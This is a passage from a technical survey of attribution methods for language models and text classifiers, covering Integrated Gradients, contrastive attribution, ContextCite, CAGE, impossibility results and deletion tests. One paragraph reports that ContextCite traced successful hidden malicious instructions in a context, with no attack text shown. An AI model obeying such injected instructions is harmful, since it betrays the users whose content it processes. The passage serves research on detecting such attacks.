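where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ is its probability. A prompt word that raises all the logits equally can get a high score for the logit and zero for the log-probability. The correlation between the log-probability and the probability was even lower, at 0.47, although plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for both. The gradient of $p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of $\log p_y$, and $p_y$ changes along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives more weight to points where the model already favours the token.

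### The self-attribution fallacy

A developer who sees 29% of the attribution on the model's own words and 25% on the question might conclude that the question mattered less. The developer would be mistaking a next-token attribution for a measure of the prompt's influence on the answer, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

In Nguyen's example, a model summarises a document and includes a false claim. The attribution for the false token highlights the words just before it in the summary and almost nothing in the document. The developer concludes that the document did not cause the error, but this does not follow from the attribution. Nearby words often get high scores because they determine what kind of word can follow. After "The film came out in", a year is likely whatever the document contains, but the document may still be the reason the model chose the wrong year.

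Nguyen's solution is to hold the summary so far fixed and attribute the false token to the document alone. This can reveal the document's direct influence but miss influence that passes through text the model has already written. Suppose a model reads a film review and writes, "The reviewer gave the film 7/10, so the review is positive." The model copied the rating from the review, and it may then predict "positive" entirely from that copy. If it does, the rating in the review has no effect on "positive" while the copy is held fixed, so it scores zero. The attribution misses the shortcut, even though changing the rating in the review to "3/10" would have changed the verdict.

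The whole-span question has the opposite problem. The rating in the review gets a high score because it makes the copied "7/10" more likely, even if the model based its verdict on the rest of the review. In that case, a developer who wanted to explain the verdict would get a false sign that it depended on the rating.

These problems may be worse in long responses. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports that early tokens depend strongly on the prompt and later tokens depend increasingly on text the model has already generated, although the prompt keeps some influence throughout.

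### Completeness in mixture-of-experts models

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many feed-forward networks, or experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Integrated Gradients runs the model on inputs between the baseline and the real text, and the router may choose different experts at different points on this path. The output can jump when the experts change, and gradients do not capture these jumps.

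In a model with one input, $x$, the router might pick an expert that returns $x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and one that returns $x + 1$ otherwise. As $x$ moves from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1, which accounts for only half the change. If the developer freezes the router on the second expert, the output rises from 1 to 2 and the score accounts for all of it, but the original model would return 0 at the baseline, not 1.

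Nguyen tested both versions on 60 questions and measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. This gap, the residual, is given as a percentage of the actual change. When the router selected experts again at each point on the path, the median residual was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the selection was frozen, the median fell steadily from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results.

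A ranking of tokens can be useful even if their scores add up to the wrong total. If two tokens should score 6 and 2 but get 3 and 1, half the total is missing but the order is still correct. Nguyen's ranking beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens when tokens were deleted in order of their scores, and for 78% when they were restored instead. The size of the residual was only weakly correlated with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). However, the results don't show that the prompt tokens were in the right order, because a random order is easy to beat and the model's own earlier words were among the tokens that could receive scores.

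All these measurements use Integrated Gradients and short answers, and most come from one small model. The 29% figure could be quite different for a long chain of reasoning or another attribution method.

### Why one word and not another

Even the choice of a single token involves several decisions. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that methods like gradient times input usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicts "barking" instead of "crying".

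Their contrastive method explains the difference between the logit of the chosen word and that of an alternative, called the foil:

$$S_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\big(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}}\big)$$

The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking". The difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities, because the normalization term over the whole vocabulary cancels. Contrastive scores therefore avoid the disagreement that Nguyen found between logits and log-probabilities.

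Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences in which an earlier word determines which next word is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They recorded how high each method ranked the deciding word, on a scale where 1 means it always came first. For pairs like this one, the contrast raised GPT-2's result for gradient times input from 0.497 to 0.860, while random scores gave 0.741. But when the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, as in "this mouse", the contrast lowered the result from 0.984 to 0.507. The ordinary method tends to highlight the preceding word anyway, which may explain its high result in these cases. The test also assumes that the model relies on the deciding word.

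Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 preferred the wrong word, which is when a developer most needs an explanation, the students were right only 52.3% of the time even with the contrastive version, little better than chance.

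The choice of foil can hide a shortcut. If a model calls a review "positive" because of its rating, an explanation with "negative" as the foil should highlight the rating. An explanation with "favourable" as the foil may not, because the rating supports both words about equally.

A suitable pair of words can also be hard to find in real errors. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first token at which a response went wrong and an alternative that would correct the response. They also required that the model clearly prefer the wrong token. Only 17% of failures on GAIA2, a test of long tasks for AI agents, met these conditions. The highest share was 41%, for mathematics problems.

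One usable case came from a prompt that banned commas. A small Qwen3 model preferred a comma to "and", and the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against that choice, as it did in a larger model. Input attributions showed a recognisable pattern in most of the usable cases from three of the four benchmarks, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. The researchers decided what counted as a pattern by inspecting the attribution maps, so they could have accepted a plausible but unfaithful map. The method also needs a single wrong token to explain, so it does not cover errors that build up over several steps.

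### Removing sentences from the context

Some prompts contain whole articles, and a score for every token would be hard to read. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score sentences instead. Their software makes copies of the context in which each sentence has a 50% chance of being present. For each copy, it computes the probability that the model assigns to its original response, then fits a linear surrogate:

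$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $f(v)$ is that probability, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The method is much like LIME, except that every copy has the same weight. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

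ContextCite's scores are meant to identify what the model used to generate its answer, whereas citations from models trained to report their sources are usually judged on whether the source supports the statement. If a model bases its answer on a sentence it misread, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score even though the sentence does not support the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two models. With 32 copies, it consistently matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and leaving out one sentence at a time. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

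ContextCite was also tested on contexts with hidden malicious instructions. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. But the model also refused without the attack, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

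Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information. Suppose the left side of the equation is 1 if at least one of these sentences is present, and 0 otherwise. With two such sentences, each gets a weight of 0.5. With ten, removing one matters only if the other nine are also absent, so each weight is 1/512, or about 0.002, which the fitting procedure would probably round to zero. All ten are missing from only one copy in 1,024, so the problem would rarely show up in 32 copies, or in the few extra copies on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate.

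ContextCite can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the birth year. ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place when it scores the second, so the source of the birth year may get no credit for the age. This is the same problem as the copied "7/10".

Each new response needs its own surrogate and set of runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out this drawback and proposes learning from attention weights instead. Rezaee and colleagues avoid the extra runs by training a network to distinguish real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. They describe its attributions as observational rather than causal, so a prompt sentence that often accompanies a certain kind of response could get a high score without influencing the response.

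### Tracing influence through the model's own text

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. It then replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these direct scores, the total influence is

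$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ through two, and so on.

If the model writes the rating in one sentence and the verdict in the next, the rating sentence might get 0.9 of its score from the rating in the review and 0.1 from the rest. The verdict might get 0.8 from the rating sentence and 0.1 from each part of the review. Direct scores would make the two parts of the review look equally important to the verdict. CAGE would give the review's rating 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the rest of the review 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

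Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on mathematics questions padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly equal credit, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 combinations of model and attribution method. With sentence removal as the underlying method, CAGE raised the score for Qwen 3 8B from 0.230 to 0.425. With Integrated Gradients, the score was almost unchanged, at 0.582 and 0.580. This measure assumes that the model relies equally on every relevant sentence, which may not be true. CAGE also did better in every comparison in which they deleted prompt sentences and measured the effect on the output.

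Because CAGE discards negative scores, it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer. It also rescales the prompt's scores so that they always sum to 1, even if the model answered from knowledge it gained in training. In that case, ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero. CAGE also treats each generated sentence as a single unit. If the model writes "The reviewer, a former soldier, gave the film 7/10" and uses only the rating for its verdict, the source of "a former soldier" also gets some of the credit.

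A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains the whole response at once. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a version in which end-of-text tokens replace the words to be explained. It keeps the response fixed and measures the change in its log-probability. It then divides this change among the words by working backwards through the network, using the average slope between the two runs at each step instead of the gradient. In the earlier example of two redundant cues, $\min(a+b, 1)$, the sum rises from 0 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 1. The average slope is 0.5, so each cue scores 0.5.

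The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace found more of the marked evidence than six other methods in all ten tests that required the model to retrieve hidden facts or follow a chain of variables. On 48 questions that require combining facts from several passages, it found all the supporting facts 85.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for AttnLRP. These tests assume that the model used the evidence researchers had marked. DeltaTrace also answers the whole-span question, so a high score for "7/10" may only mean the model copied the rating into its response.

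## What attribution scores cannot determine

An attribution reduces a model's treatment of a text to one number per word, so different models can have the same numbers. For example, two models can have the same score for the rating "7/10" but respond differently when someone changes it. This matters to a developer looking for shortcuts, though it matters little if the models differ only in their internal steps and give the same output on every text.

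### Same function, different steps

Consider two programs that multiply two numbers. One computes $x_1 x_2$ directly, and the other computes

$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

Suppose one program computes $x_1x_2$ and another computes $((x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2)/4$. Expanding the squares in the second leaves $4x_1x_2/4$, so the programs agree on every input. At (3, 2), both return 6. Both also have the gradient $(x_2, x_1)$. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 2), the gradient at the point $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$ is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, which averages to (1, 1.5) over the line. Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 3 and 2, gives Integrated Gradients scores of 3 and 3. Because the scores are the same for both programs, they cannot be used to determine which one produced the 6.

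Sundararajan and colleagues use the term implementation invariance for the requirement that two networks that give the same output on every input get the same attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which has nothing to do with the details of the network. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and they see no reason for the explanations to differ. SHAP is also implementation invariant, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), as are other methods that use only a model's outputs or its true gradients. As a result, how a model combines its inputs cannot be determined from their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or the network's logic.

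Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the individual steps, so it need not be implementation invariant. If it splits the relevance of a product equally between the factors, it gives 3 and 3 for both programs above, but its scores can differ for a product of three numbers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example of inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the third gets a relevance of 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first number gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In both cases, setting any one of the inputs to zero changes the output from 24 to 0. A developer could conclude that the third input matters twice as much as the first, or half as much, depending only on the order of multiplication.

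The same paper found this effect in small image networks that use attention without a softmax, where the product of queries, keys and values can be grouped in either order. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents that regrouping, so it is less clear how often the problem arises there.

Developers may have to restructure a network before they explain it. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs by fixed amounts after training. Merging such a layer into a neighbouring linear layer leaves every output unchanged but can change the relevance scores. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, merged these layers in several image networks and found that explanations generally improved, although the benefit depended on how they measured quality. They also note that developers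 must choose propagation rules and settings for each layer.

Transformers involve similar choices. For BERT on film reviews, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports that scores computed with the attention weights held constant matched the effect of leaving out tokens more closely than AttnLRP's scores did. But AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores.

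### Same scores, different behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result that matters more for finding shortcuts, because it concerns models with different outputs. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output over several baselines. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent filling have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but leave the proof to future work.

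They treat the search for shortcuts as a hypothesis test. A developer sees the scores for one input and must decide whether the model relies on a certain feature. The model ignores the feature if its output stays the same when the feature moves within a given range around its current value, and relies on it if the output changes by at least some chosen amount. Specificity is the probability that the developer correctly clears a model that ignores the feature, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging one that relies on it. Low specificity therefore means many false alarms, and low sensitivity means many misses. Both probabilities refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem states that

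$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for any way of reading the scores. A developer who never looks at the scores and flags 30% of models at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which is already the best combination the bound allows.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. The set of possible models must include models that behave in the specified way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores are correct.

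A model $f$ with a single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the baseline is 0, and the developer wants to know how the output responds when the feature changes by up to 0.2. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output from 0.8 to 1.2 | Score | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.25x$ | 1 | 1 | None |
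| B | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| C | $1.5x$ | $2-x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond in three different ways to a small increase in the feature. C has a positive score even though raising the feature lowers the model's output. Models A and D behave identically near the input but have different scores. This is possible because the score also depends on the output at the baseline, and the output can vary in almost any way between the baseline and the region the developer cares about. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for one feature at a time.

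The bound holds because A and B both have a score of 1, so any rule that uses only the score must flag both with the same probability $h$. It then correctly clears A with probability $1-h$ and correctly flags B with probability $h$. The worst-case specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and the worst-case sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

The plain gradient does not depend on a baseline. At the input, it is 0 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D, which correctly describes all four. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient makes no errors when the changes to the input are small enough. Their proof chooses the range of changes separately for each model, although the theorem is worded as if one range could serve a whole class of models. No single range works for a class that contains every piecewise linear function, because a model can be flat up to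 1.01 and steep after that. The gradient is therefore reliable for very small changes to a given model's input, but it does not indicate how small they must be.

### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case bound can rest on a single pair of models, and training might rarely produce such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues first respond with a result about averages. For example, suppose the models are $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the baselines have values that average 0 and squares that average 0.6. At $x = 1$, the slope is $2a - 1$ and the attribution score is $0.4a - 1$. For about 30% of the models, $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, so the output rises with the feature but the score is negative. For functions of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of wrong signs between 25% and 50%.

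They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To find out how a network really behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points.

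They used the scores to make two predictions. The first used a score's sign and size to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second used only the size to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 thresholds for each, so a poor choice of threshold cannot explain the results.

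SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but it was often near chance with both. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On image data, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for local slopes to be informative.

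These results suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond unusual functions. However, the image experiments tested individual pixels, and a network seldom depends much on any one of them. A method might find a shortcut that covers many pixels, such as a hospital tag, even if it ranks single pixels badly. The experiments also tested fairly small changes, whereas a developer who suspects a shortcut usually wants to know what happens when the cue disappears.

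### What carries over to text

Words do not vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, such as the rating in a review. Suppose one classifier returns 1 for a review with any rating and 0 when a mask token replaces the rating. Another returns 1 for "7/10" but 0 for both "4/10" and the mask. If nothing else affects the output and the mask is the baseline, "7/10" scores 1 in both cases. Replacing it with "4/10" changes only the second classifier's output. The score compares "7/10" with the mask, so it contains no information about the output for any other rating.

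If absence is the baseline and a model adds up separate contributions from its words, a complete and linear attribution method gives each word a score equal to the effect of deleting it. This no longer holds when words interact. For the two redundant cues described earlier, with output $\min(a+b, 1)$, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each cue 0.5. They give the same scores to a model that returns $(a+b)/2$. Deleting one cue leaves the first model's output at 1 but lowers the second's to 0.5, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell whether deleting a cue would change the output.

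It is not settled whether transformers are flexible enough to meet the theorem's third assumption. Leemann and colleagues prove that simple transformers cannot be additive, but their proof does not apply when mask tokens keep the length of the text fixed, so it does not rule out a model like $(a+b)/2$ in that case.

The gradient's accuracy for tiny changes to an embedding is of little use in text, because the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another, and their embeddings may be far apart. For example, the gradient at the embedding of "7" may poorly predict how the model's output changes when "7" is replaced with "4".

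Some methods fall outside the theorem because they are not complete and linear. *Matryoshka attribution*, for example, learns an ordering of a model's components by directly optimising a chosen objective, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the ordering unchanged. LIME and the plain gradient are also outside the theorem, but they did no better than guessing on images.

A high score can still be a useful clue. If most sentiment classifiers for which "7/10" scores high change their prediction when the rating changes, a developer has good reason to investigate such a score. But we can only learn whether this is true by running such models on edited reviews. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this kind of test for questions about a particular model.

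### Rankings that change with retraining

When features are correlated, two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies how this affects rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, measured, for example, by the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. The paper considers three conditions for such a ranking. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It is stable if it stays the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that scores add up to a change in output.

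No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if two models score a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose "10/10" and "masterpiece" nearly always occur together, and a model from one training run scores "10/10" higher while a model from another scores "masterpiece" higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say "10/10". To be stable, it must keep that order for the second model, but to be faithful to that model, it must put "masterpiece" first.

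This contradiction follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stable ranking cannot depend on the model it is supposed to describe. It is more informative to measure how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean that their order was random. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable mainly when the features are also about equally useful.

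In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%. Some of this instability comes from how the data are split. In the breast cancer experiment, 162 of 435 pairs were unstable when each model had its own split into training and test sets. When Caraker and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed, the number fell to 102.

One recommendation is to average the scores of at least 25 models and report ties between features that still can't be distinguished. For one pair of size measurements, the flip rate was still 30% with averages of 25 models. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, whereas a developer who has to repair one sentiment classifier needs to know whether that classifier uses "10/10" or "masterpiece". If two classifiers have learned different cues, faithful scores for them should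 differ.

Very little of this evidence concerns language models. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on film reviews and compared the attention that neighbouring tokens received. Only 14.5% of the pairs had a flip rate above 10%, and the rankings of whole sentences were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.956. They report a much higher figure, 88%, for ten copies of DistilBERT with added random noise, but ordinary training does not produce such copies. Caraker and colleagues call these results preliminary, and attention weights are a doubtful measure of what a model relies on.

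Zafar and colleagues compared retrained transformers and found that the top-scoring words overlapped only partly. Their comparison is more relevant to text because it used attributions and several datasets. People can also deliberately alter a model so that its explanations change but its behaviour hardly does.

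## Testing explanations by deleting words

If an attribution correctly identifies the words a classifier relies on, removing those words should change the classifier's output. Most tests of faithfulness use this idea. Occlusion and LIME also remove words, but to produce scores. A deletion test takes finished scores from any method and checks whether the model's behavior matches them.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

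DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard measures. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the words with the highest scores, and $m$ the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the words in $r$. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the probability a lot. It also has low sufficiency, because its words alone are enough for nearly the same prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a ten-word review a 0.95 probability of being positive. A developer removes the top one, two or five words, and then does the reverse and keeps only those words:

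| Top words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.07 |

Plotting the second column against the number of words removed gives a deletion curve. The average fall, here 0.50, is a simple estimate of the area between this curve and the original output, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). DeYoung and colleagues calculate it from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

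DeYoung and colleagues tried the measures on a BERT model with a recurrent layer on top. For film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for the plain gradient, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence, so the most plausible of the three explanations was the least faithful by this measure. LIME's lead is not surprising, since it chooses words by testing how deleting them changes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

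### Texts with holes in them

A review with half its words deleted is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may change because the evidence is gone, or just because the text is strange.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that models can behave strangely on texts with words deleted. They used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important words for as long as the prediction stays the same. One reading-comprehension model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a passage, with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of zero.

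Questions in the SQuAD dataset could be cut to an average of 2.3 words, and hypotheses in the inference dataset SNLI to 1.5, without changing the model's prediction. Crowd workers' score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the reduced questions, and they showed little consistent preference between these and questions that had lost words at random. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to the models' overconfidence on unfamiliar text. The models predate BERT, but the concern applies to any model with the same overconfidence. When Feng and colleagues trained the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average reduced SQuAD question grew to 5.0 words and accuracy did not fall.

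The results are harder to interpret than they look. In another example, the passage named the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" was the first word deleted, and the model's confidence hardly changed. The model may never use the team's name, in which case a low score for "Broncos" is faithful and exposes a fault in the model. Or it may use the name when there is one and guess when there isn't. Replacing "Broncos" with the other team's name would help to settle this, and it would leave the question complete.

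In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the usual objection needs better support. For one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. Their concern is what determines the new output. Suppose we fine-tune BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The explanation compares the model's outputs for the word and the mask. Because the mask never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the output for it depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. The explanation therefore partly reflects those weights and settings, although people expect it to describe what the model learned from data.

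How the developer removes words also matters. Hase and colleagues used five methods to remove random tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. Two methods, inserting mask tokens and blocking attention to the removed positions, reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting mask tokens did. Averaging over a language model's suggested replacements, which should give the most natural text, regularly reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did.

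### Retraining after removal

One response is to train a new model on inputs that already have parts removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach for images as *Remove and Retrain*, or ROAR. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the scores identified useful information. Retraining requires the most computation of any step, and the benchmark repeats it five times for every method and level of removal.

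ROAR can rate a faithful explanation as unfaithful when the data contain redundant cues. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely only on "great", and a faithful attribution would then highlight only that word. But a model retrained without "great" can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high. Their recursive version masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with it, and masks the next 10%. The new scores should rank "liked" highly, so that it is masked next.

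They summarise each deletion curve as a percentage. Random scores get 0, and a method would get 100 if accuracy fell at once to its level on fully masked text. These are some of the results for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI inference | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
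| bAbI-3, artificial stories | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated Gradients did best on the first two datasets and worst on the others, although the estimates for the last two are very uncertain. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method for all text classifiers. They also found that Integrated Gradients was rarely worth the extra computing time. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the listed time was 10 minutes with the plain gradient and 2 hours 10 minutes with Integrated Gradients. They consider the test infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

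Masking can also reveal the correct label to the retrained model. The scores in these tests explain the correct label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that "bad" means a review is positive, which makes the method look less faithful than it is. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a different problem, a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

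The bigger drawback for anyone looking for shortcuts is that ROAR never tests their own model. It trains new ones, which may learn different rules. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the result describes an architecture trained on a dataset rather than any one trained model.

### Models that accept masks

A developer can avoid repeated retraining by preparing the model for missing words from the start. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, keeping the label but removing most of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

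It also changed the test scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on a scale where 100 is a probability of 1. Part of the higher figure probably came from the ordinary model's reaction to unfamiliar text. Hase and colleagues also tried a crude alternative to attribution, which draws random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the test. With about the same amount of computation, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. They then developed a better search, which had the best sufficiency score on every dataset. But if someone chooses an explanation for its score on a deletion test, that score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

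Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a similar method. They masked a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in half of each training batch. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on 16 datasets but needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. They also compared the model's internal vectors for masked texts with those for masked validation texts. The two sets of vectors were similar after masked fine-tuning but often differed after ordinary fine-tuning.

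On film-review sentences, the area between the deletion curves for random scores and occlusion scores was 51.6 points. For Integrated Gradients, it was 31.8 with signed scores and 13.7 with unsigned scores. Signed gradient times input did worse than random, at −3.7. A search that optimised the test directly reached 56.4. Madsen and colleagues expected methods based on masking to do best because the model now supports masking. These methods have a second advantage because the test also measures importance by masking.

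This approach suits models that already have a mask token, but it doesn't help with a finished model that was trained differently. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) move the masking into pretraining. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by reconstructing masked tokens, so it is trained to handle a mask as missing information. They consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention and the model's training included that kind of intervention. Replacing words with zero vectors or random tokens usually fails the second condition, so the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

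Training a classifier on masked text can cause the deletion test to miss shortcuts. If the rating is often masked in the training reviews, the classifier has to learn to predict sentiment from the other words. Suppose it relies on "7/10" when the rating is visible and on the praise when it isn't. Masking the rating then leaves the prediction at "positive", so the rating appears unimportant in the deletion test, although changing it to "3/10" would reverse the prediction. Conditional filling causes the same kind of miss, but here the classifier itself compensates for the missing rating by using the other words.

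### Scores that depend on the model

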